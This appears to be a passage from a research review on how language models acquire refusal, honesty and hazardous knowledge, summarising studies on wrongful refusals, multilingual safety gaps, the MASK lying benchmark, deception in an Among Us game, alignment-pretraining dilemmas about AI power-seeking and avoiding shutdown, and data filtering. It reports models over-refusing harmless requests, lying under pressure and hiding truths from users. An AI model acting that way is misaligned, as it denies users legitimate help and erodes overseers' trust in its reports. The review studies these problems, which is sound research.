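The same spreading causes wrongful refusals. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but it shares wording with violent requests. Lu and colleagues found that K was also high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and that it stayed high throughout fine-tuning. As their models learned to refuse more of the harmful prompts, they also refused more of the harmless look-alikes, eventually more than 20 percent of them. Early in training, the probability of refusing even ordinary questions rose to about 10 percent.

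So the rough sense of harm that models get from pretraining doesn't separate dangerous requests well from harmless ones that use similar words. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushed apart a model's internal representations of the two groups, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. This reduced wrongful refusals with little loss of safety, although the look-alikes came from one of the five tests they used to measure wrongful refusals.

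The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that follows it. They trained separate models on the statement, the reason, or both. The table shows how often Llama answered harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
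|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| 512 | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 67% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 66% | 34% |

All of these versions complied with at most 6 percent of openly harmful requests. More safety training mainly made the model less useful when the training used stock statements, but hardly reduced its usefulness when it used reasons alone. Any answer with a disclaimer counted as a refusal, so many users would judge the models less harshly than the absolute figures suggest. The differences between the columns are more informative.

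A further experiment by Kim and Kim suggests that the model partly learns to associate the stock apology with particular words in requests. They added the apology only to training answers whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72 percent of harmless requests containing it, down from 88 percent.

Wrongful refusals come from models learning refusal quickly and too broadly, so they fit poorly with the idea that models learn it late. Rarity matters mainly for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because safety data may contain thousands of violent uses of "kill" and almost no questions about killing a computer process.

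Some developers have moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Detailed help with a crime scores zero however useful it is. A refusal that explains itself and points to something better can still earn a fair reward.

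Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with this method and one with conventional refusal training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. But the method requires finer judgement than refusing does. For example, a question about car theft may deserve a broad overview of common tactics, and the model has to know which details would help a thief. That judgement may depend on rare, specialised knowledge even where refusing does not.

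### Refusal across languages

Comparing languages is the best test of whether thin coverage weakens refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

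| Language's share of web text | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| More than 1% | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 78.9% |
| Less than 0.1% | 43.9% |

The models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the rarest languages. The drop in refusals of harmful requests varied by model. Google's Gemma refused 94.5 percent in the most common languages and 70.3 percent in the rarest, while Qwen fell from 85.6 to 28.8 percent. The automatic judge mistook other answers for refusals more often than the reverse, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

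This pattern looks like what the tail argument predicts, although the models often still detected the harm. Aziz and colleagues scored the harmfulness of requests from each model's internal activity, using a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in common languages. The same direction also separated them well in most of the rarer languages, including many in which the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in rare languages scored lower, so fewer reached the level at which the model normally refused.

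The researchers could restore many refusals by strengthening this internal signal, and rarer languages needed a larger boost. They then built a small classifier to decide when to do this, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. This correction widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The examples adjusted a threshold, since a few dozen could not have taught the models a new language or a new sense of harm. Some requests still got no refusal even with the stronger signal.

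A weak model may also look safe in a language because it knows the language too poorly to help anyone, and it could become more dangerous as its command of the language improves. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the aim of 99.2 percent of English requests, but only 10 to 48.4 percent of requests in four lower-resource languages. In an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled harmless, only 40 percent were genuine refusals. In just over half, the model had evaded the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

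Some newer models show almost no gap between languages. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4 and 99.5 percent of harmful requests in all nine combinations of languages that *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested. Neuwinger and colleagues tested leading open models in up to 60 languages, and two of the models complied with at most about 1 percent of harmful requests, both in English and in translation. Of the others, one refused every English request on one test but complied with about 14 percent after translation, while another complied more often in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human reviewers, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, by an amount that depended on the type of harm.

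When Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety examples in 44 languages, compliance with harmful requests fell nearly as much in other languages as in those 44. This is evidence against the idea that a model must learn to refuse separately in each language. However, the training also increased wrongful refusals in several models, and later training on preferred and rejected answers reversed only part of that increase.

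None of this establishes whether the gap comes from rarity in web text or in safety data, because languages that are scarce on the web are probably scarce in safety data too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* proposes that scarcity on the web could weaken a model's recognition of harm, while scarcity in safety data could weaken its tendency to refuse. Separating these effects would require training models on different amounts of web text and safety data in a language, varying each independently.

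Wrongful refusals can follow the same pattern on a much smaller scale. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on legitimate medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, declined 16 of 3,600 questions, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. The three newer models declined two, one and none.

### Unfamiliar subjects

There is less evidence on subjects that safety data cover thinly. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in harmful requests with local groups, institutions and events, which safety data in English would rarely mention. After the change, five of the seven leading models complied less often on one set of requests, and six of seven did on the other. If obscurity alone weakened refusal, the models should have complied more often.

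With the wording held fixed, the local and general versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the failures were on the same underlying requests. A test using only general terms would therefore have given a fair estimate of the failure rate but missed many of the individual failures.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 openly available models and found that how well they refused hateful content depended on the group under attack. Models tended to be cautious about prominent racial and religious groups, sometimes refusing harmless remarks about them, but weaker at rejecting attacks on disabled people. The highest rate of harmful compliance for any group was 8.99 percent, for mental disability. Thin coverage in the safety data is one plausible reason, but the audit did not examine the data.

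### Families of models

Al Hasan and Biswas found that models of similar size behaved very differently, which suggests that size is not the main factor in whether a model can refuse. They obtained the following results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 11.12% | 0.30% |
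| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata, 7 billion | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of giving harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen did well on both, so a model that refuses more is evidently not always better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

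Refusal behaviour varied less within a family of models than between families. On a test of hateful content, the rate of wrongful refusals rose only from 6.62 to 8.61 percent between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12 percent. Wrongful refusals also stayed low across successive Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that developers' post-training goals shape refusal more than model size does.

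The evidence for this is only suggestive. With so few generations per family, the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for wrongful refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers), and the two automatic judges often disagreed about what was harmful. The Llama figures also compare models of nearly the same size, so they are better evidence about successive generations than about scale. Kim and Kim's experiment provides some evidence on scale, because they held the recipe fixed from 2 to 72 billion parameters and saw little change.

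They also show how different one pretrained model can become under different post-training. The assistant that Mistral released complied with 69 and 78 percent of the requests on the two tests of open harm. After Kim and Kim trained the corresponding base model on 256 refusals, it complied with 1 percent on the first test and none on the second. But it also answered fewer harmless look-alikes, 52 percent against 89 percent for Mistral's assistant. Here the developer's choice of post-training data affected compliance much more than anything in the web text did.

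### Does learning to refuse earlier make refusal sturdier?

If models refuse unreliably because they learn refusal late, developers could try teaching it earlier. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did this by turning the most harmful passages in a collection of web text into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. It then mixed these dialogues into the pretraining text.

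Similar training can change a base model before any fine-tuning. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), pretraining that included regular reflections on safety cut the share of harmful completions from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent in one version and 1.01 percent in another. But models given early safety training can still refuse harmless requests. The same paper describes an earlier safety-pretrained model that declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the request inappropriate.

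Sam and colleagues tested whether the timing matters. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each and varied when the safety material entered:

- from the start (0 percent)
- after 20 percent of the tokens
- after 60 percent of the tokens
- never, with only safe text throughout

The delayed versions were also trained only on safe text until the change. The safety material then added harmful passages rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and it added dialogues containing refusals. In one set of experiments, it also included a warning tag scattered through harmful passages. All the models later received the same post-training, which contained refusals too. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, to see how well their behaviour lasted.

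They produced answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam develops ten answers in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag. The safest starting times were as follows.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
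| Automated adversarial attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which suggests that removing harmful text does not by itself teach a model to refuse. Starting early did not visibly harm general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2 percent with a start at 0 percent, 36.7 at 20 percent, 35.6 at 60 percent and 36.1 with safe text only. Under ordinary sampling, models with a start at 0 or 20 percent also answered slightly more harmless requests.

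The results after mathematics training are the most direct evidence on how sturdy the safety training is. With ordinary sampling, starting safety training 20 percent of the way through pretraining gave the best protection, so starting early seems to help, but starting at the very beginning brought no further gain. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs some general understanding of language before safety training can teach it more than shallow rules. SafeBeam instead depends on how accurately the model predicts the warning tag, and a model trained to do this throughout pretraining should predict it more accurately.

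The experiment changed the amount of safety material along with the timing. The model that started at 0 percent trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20 percent and 240 billion for a start at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety material did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But a benefit from starting early and harm from too much repetition could still have offset each other. The error margins for ordinary sampling came from five sets of answers, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the pretraining.

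The experiment gives little support to the fourth premise, that models don't reliably retain what they learn late. Models that first saw safety material 60 percent of the way through training often did as well as or better than models that saw it from the start. Where they did worse, they had also seen less than half as much of it. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of refusals and change only when they appear in training.

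## Honesty under pressure and other choices

Honesty is harder to test than refusal. A tester can usually recognise a refusal from the answer alone, but to recognise a lie, the tester also has to know what the model would have said without pressure to answer falsely. Many tests that developers have presented as measures of honesty don't check this.

### Lying and being wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of lying from philosophy. A model lies if it states something that differs from what it believes and intends its audience to accept the statement as true. It is inaccurate if its belief is false, so a model can be honest and wrong at the same time.

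Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues use a working definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to mislead, as long as it answers related questions consistently. Larger models pass this consistency check more often, which complicates any comparison by size, because a model with no belief about a question can't lie about it.

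TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, shows how a test can fail to distinguish lying from being wrong. It measures how often a model gives plausible-sounding but false answers, such as popular misconceptions. Scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often, and then rose in models that were larger still. Differences in knowledge alone could explain both trends. A tiny model asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may write something irrelevant, a larger one may have learned the myth, and a still larger one may have learned the correction too. The theory of rare skills predicts this order if the myth is more common in the training text than the correction, but the order can arise without any of the three models lying.

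Other safety tests have the same problem. In 2024 Ren and several of the same colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. They called it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as progress on safety. A developer who only taught a model more facts could report that it had become more honest.

### How MASK detects a lie

MASK contains 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are held back to show whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example is about a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The test then works in three steps:

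1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation that rewards a false statement. It might have to write a press release for an organisation that would look bad if the truth came out.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict, the test records that the model has no belief.
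3. A second language model works out which version of the proposition each answer commits to, and a program compares the two versions. If they differ, the model lied. If the answer under pressure was too vague to commit to anything, it counts as evasion.

Some pressure prompts concern widely known facts. Others give the model a fact privately and encourage it to tell the user something else, or ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood. Still others ask for invented statistics, disinformation or the rest of a draft that already contains false claims. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and prompts that claim new evidence, since such evidence might change what the model believes instead of leading it to misstate its beliefs.

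They checked the method in two ways. The automatic labels matched their own 86.4 percent of the time on 150 hand-labelled examples. They also took OpenAI's GPT-4o out of its assigned role after it had answered and asked whether its answer was true. Its reply matched the test's label 83.6 percent of the time in cases marked as clearly honest or clearly a lie.

The prompts are harder than those in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard for the private examples, contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against seven models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The share of lies on MASK is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model lies to its users, though it can still show which models lie more readily under pressure.

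### Larger models know more and lie no less

Most of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested lied on more than a third of the examples. The rate was 63 percent for xAI's Grok 2, 44.5 percent for GPT-4o and 26.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model was explicitly honest even half the time.

Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

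This is a problem for the argument that honesty is a rare skill. If small models fail to be honest because they haven't yet learned how, larger models should do better. Larger models were more accurate on the same propositions, but they were not more honest.

However, the negative correlation is partly a product of the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model did not lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise it. The model that lied least, a Llama with one billion parameters, lied on 13 percent of examples, was explicitly honest on 14 percent, and did neither on the other 73 percent. When Ren and colleagues dropped the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. In the online post that introduced *The MASK Benchmark*, they claim only that honesty does not improve with scale, and say they are not confident that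 it declines.

A reader of that post suggested counting only clear statements, by dividing the number of honest answers by the total number of honest answers and lies. The reader calculated that this weakened the correlation between accuracy and honesty from −0.72 to −0.57. The team replied that both measures were valid, but they were unsure whether it was fair to compare models on different sets of examples.

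The same measure can be applied within a single model family. This also reduces the differences in post-training that complicate size comparisons across companies, since Alibaba presumably trained its Qwen 2.5 models in broadly similar ways. The last column below is calculated from Ren and colleagues' figures.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Honest share of clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
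| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 51% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 43% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 36% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 40% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 32% |

The smallest model's even split is not evidence of honesty, since random answers to yes-or-no propositions would produce the same result. But from 3 billion parameters upwards, accuracy rises by about 19 points while the honest share falls by 16. Other families show less of a trend. In Llama 3.1, the honest share was 44 percent at 8 billion parameters, 38 percent at 70 billion and 44 percent at 405 billion.

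The decline may occur because larger models are also better at following instructions. Most pressure prompts give the model a role and an employer's interests to protect. A model that plays the role more skilfully will lie more, unless something else it has learned outweighs the instruction. If so, scale improves two conflicting abilities, and whether the model lies depends on which one the developer has taught it to put first.

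Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted how often a model lied at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 percent of examples in a single try and on 42.1 percent at least once in ten tries. If every example had the same 26.6 percent chance of producing a lie, ten independent tries would have produced at least one lie on 95 percent of them. The model never lied on most examples, so its honesty varied much more between situations than between answers to the same prompt. Lies were less concentrated in the smallest Qwen model, whose rate rose from 15.4 to 41.1 percent over ten tries, than in the largest, whose rate rose from 49.2 to 61.9 percent.

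### What post-training can change

A model that lies under pressure can usually still tell the truth. When Ren and colleagues added a short instruction to be honest, written as if from the developer, the honesty score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters rose by 12.2 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a stronger intervention that shifts a model's internal activity in directions associated with honesty while it writes. Without any retraining, this raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, from 53.6 percent to as much as 81.2 percent. The starting score is close to the one Ren and colleagues got by counting evasion as not lying, so part of the gain may come from vaguer answers. Even so, the model evidently did not need to be larger or read more text to lie less.

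Scores published in 2026 differ widely between developers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45 percent for CWM, a programming model from Meta, and for most of the models it was compared with, but 88.3 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of a system card Anthropic published in April 2026, lists 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. These scores show that large models can be highly honest under this kind of pressure.

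The scores also change quickly within one company. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, points out that xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, although the company had just set itself a limit of 50 percent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27 percent for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. During training, xAI had lowered the reward for answers that a judging model rated as deceptive or otherwise harmful. The company suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement. It blames the same change for a worse result on system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 went along with them in 32 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4.

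xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports much lower dishonesty rates, 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6, but the grading has changed. An answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. That is reasonable, but many MASK prompts assign the model a role, so the new rule could account for a large part of the fall from 27 percent.

There is some evidence that scale helps once a developer trains for honesty. Anthropic's scores from April 2026 rise with capability, from Sonnet to Opus to Mythos. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment but fell short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models. But on the private MASK examples, Scale Labs scored Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3 percent and the more capable Opus 4 at 87.9 percent, both with extended reasoning switched on.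 This reversal between generations suggests that honesty does not simply increase with scale.

So the objection about post-training is largely right, and the correlation of −0.60 can't be read as the effect of size alone. But the objection does little to support the tail argument. If a developer's choices can move a model's score by 30 or 40 points, its honesty is not limited mainly by how much a model of its size has had time to learn.

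MASK also measures only false statements. It counts leaving out the truth as evasion, and it can't detect deception by action. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, studied both words and actions in a three-dimensional version of the game Among Us, where two impostors among eight players secretly eliminate the rest. Models playing impostors pretended to do the crew's tasks, waited to attack until nobody was watching, and made up alibis afterwards. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crew members, so skill at deceiving seems to come with general ability. But the game requires impostors to deceive, so it measures models' ability to deceive more than their tendency to do it.

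### Whether reasoning first makes a model more honest

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could make them more honest, by helping them detect false statements, or less honest, by helping them plan better lies.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found that reasoning before answering made language models more honest. The team gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chose between two options, either immediately or after reasoning for a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64. The team tested six openly available models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, as well as Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

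When the models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty in about 80 percent of cases, and less often as the consequences of honesty got worse. Reasoning made them more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally helped more. In the human studies the paper cites, people given time to deliberate tended to be less honest.

The arguments in the reasoning do not fully explain the effect. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from reasoning texts and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were about 97 percent accurate when the original model had recommended honesty, but only 53 percent, barely better than chance, when it had recommended deception. Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons, and the choice to deceive that followed was surprising.

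They propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance tends to move a model back towards honesty. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer and adding random noise to the model's internal activity all reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones. Some of this difference arises simply because honest answers are more common. If a model picks the honest option 80 percent of the time on every dilemma, a second try will reverse 80 percent of its deceptive answers and only 20 percent of its honest ones, whatever happens inside it. A better test used equal numbers of reasoning texts that switched from honesty to deception and from deception to honesty. The team asked the model for a decision after every sentence. Runs of honest decisions lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones, even when the model finally chose to deceive.

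The fourth premise of the tail argument suggests the reverse. If models learned honesty late and only barely, we would expect honest answers to be the fragile ones.

However, the dilemmas are gentler than MASK's scenarios, because the model advises somebody else and has no role to protect. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie also requires a false statement, so accepting praise in silence doesn't count as one.

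Studies that apply more direct pressure are less encouraging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment that followed the MASK method and found models substantially dishonest, with about 83 percent yielding to pressure. Neither greater scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty, and reasoning may, according to the summary, help a model deceive more cleverly. There were also large differences between model families of similar size and accuracy. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* covers a wider range of risks and reports that reasoning models are far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

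Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways too. The Scale Labs leaderboard includes a few models tested at more than one setting.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1% | 49.5% |
| o3-mini | 49.7% (low) | 46.8% (high) |

Reasoning was associated with a clear gain for Claude and no detectable change for the other two. Perhaps it helps a model act on whatever its training taught it to prioritize. That is usually honesty in an open dilemma, but it may be the job when a system prompt describes one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that models' honesty scores fell when graders looked only at the final response and not at the reasoning before it. Some models had apparently written the truth in their reasoning and then given the user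 a different answer.

### Changing how often a model reads about well-behaved AI

All the studies above test finished models, so they can't show how the training text affects a model's choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed that text. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI. Much of that writing describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power.

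Claude Opus 4.5 helped write the 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one acceptable and one that would serve an AI pursuing its own ends. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The questions cover power-seeking and attempts to avoid shutdown as well as deception and sycophancy, so they test more than honesty under pressure.

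The team generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The documents were news reports, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts about an AI in a similar situation. They came in two versions, one where the AI acted well, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative, and one where it acted badly. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to test whether any effect extended to other questions.

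The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and one on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. Each had one of the two kinds of synthetic document. All four models then received the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the system prompt instructed the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

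| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, which extended to questions the documents did not cover. Most of the effect remained after post-training on about two million conversations. After post-training, without the system prompt, the model trained on these documents made bad choices 13 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

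These results support one part of the tail argument, because they show that how often a behaviour appears in the pretraining text can strongly affect what a model of fixed size tends to do. They fit less well with the idea that good behaviour fails because it is too rare to learn. The filtered model had read hardly anything about how an AI should act in such situations, yet it chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The balance between good and bad examples seems to matter more than whether there are enough good ones to pass some threshold.

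The experiment also made the good examples common compared with those in the long tail. In the earlier worked example of the quantization model, a skill that helps on one token in 100 is learned about 12th. Tice and colleagues did not test frequencies of one token in 10,000 or one in a million. But they found that rates of bad choices settled early in the last stage of pretraining, so much less material might have been enough.

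Timing mattered in a way that the fourth premise does not predict. In another version, the team trained the finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. This took about an eleventh as much synthetic text as adding such documents throughout training, but it cut bad choices on the article questions to 1 percent. After post-training and without a system prompt, the rate was 15 percent, close to the 13 percent for the model that had seen such documents from the start. A tendency learned just before post-training therefore lasted almost as well as one learned from the start. When the team spread the documents over the last 50 billion tokens instead, the rate was higher, at 24 percent, and the team has no clear explanation for the difference.

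Bad examples had a less consistent effect. When they appeared throughout pretraining, the model behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned what it looks like. When they appeared only at the end of pretraining, the rate of bad choices rose to 74 percent and was still 46 percent after post-training.

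The kind of example mattered as well as the amount. The team tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This worked much less well than the documents about specific high-stakes situations. Stories about an AI with general good character had little effect on how models answered questions about deceiving a developer, at least in models of this size.

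The test has several limitations. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 45 percent for ordinary text is closer to chance than to a consistent preference for misbehaving. The synthetic documents described the same situations as the article questions and gave the approved choice. The textbook questions were new, but the same model had written them to the same pattern, so a model might simply learn to recognise the approved option. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak to be tested as agents, so the gap between described dilemmas and real tasks that worried Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young remains. They could do only one training run for each condition, so their error margins reflect variation in how the questions were worded but not variation between seeds.

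They also found that the good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely.

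## Hazardous capabilities: which are rare knowledge and which are not

Someone who wanted to cause serious harm with a model's help might need specialist facts, practical know-how or a common skill that also has harmful uses. Specialist facts include unusual properties of a microbe that only a few research papers mention. Practical know-how includes telling by eye whether cells in a dish are healthy, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Programming is the clearest example of a common skill with harmful uses, because anyone who can read a program closely enough to fix its faults can also look for one to exploit.

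The long-tail argument fits specialist facts best. A model has to store them one by one, and Gu and colleagues found, using invented biographies, that a model may never learn facts that are too rare for its size. Know-how is even rarer in text, and much of it is never written down, so a larger model can't learn that part just by learning rarer things. Harmful uses of programming have little to do with the long tail, since public code is plentiful.

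Researchers can test whether a capability depends on a small set of documents by training a model without them. The model should then lack the capability unless it can put it together from other material. This test can show that a capability depends on certain text, but not that the text is rare. For example, a model trained without any French text would not know French, even though French text is common.

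### Models that never read the relevant papers

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two entries from a list of technical terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and cleared nearly half, so the stricter filter evidently removed a lot of harmless science too.

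The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about facts related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent, so a model could score well without knowing any biology. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a cloze version that scored each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

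So the models did not derive the missing facts from the rest of biology. This fits Li's argument, based on the questions of graded obscurity, that a model has to store such facts rather than derive them.

Filtering also held up longer under further training than safeguards added after pretraining did. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it, so the knowledge was still there. The same training gave the filtered models no knowledge of the removed subject. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood.

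However, the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. They did well on questions about a research paper if the prompt included its abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it, which models learn from all kinds of documents. If a model can search the web, filtering therefore protects only against the misuse of facts that are hard to find.

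### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter can miss small pieces of knowledge in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its developers trained it on English documents, but a few contained a sentence or phrase of French, and the model learned some basic French from them.

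Rathi and Radford therefore tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities. They wanted to make the models bad at medicine while keeping them good at neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using a classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them, and in another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

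To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computation if the filter removed tokens, and about 30 times less if it removed whole documents. Both figures grew with model size.

The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. When developers increase parameters and text together, as Rathi and Radford did, computation grows roughly with the square of model size. Their largest model would then have used only about 870 times as much computation as their smallest, so the equivalent unfiltered model would be smaller than any in that range. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between the two methods.

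On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers were often fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or non-science subjects.

It makes sense that filtering affects larger models more. A small model would have learned little specialised medicine anyway, so removing the text makes less difference to it than to a larger model, which would have learned more of the rare facts. This fits the premise that models learn rarer knowledge only at larger sizes, though medicine as a whole is far from rare.

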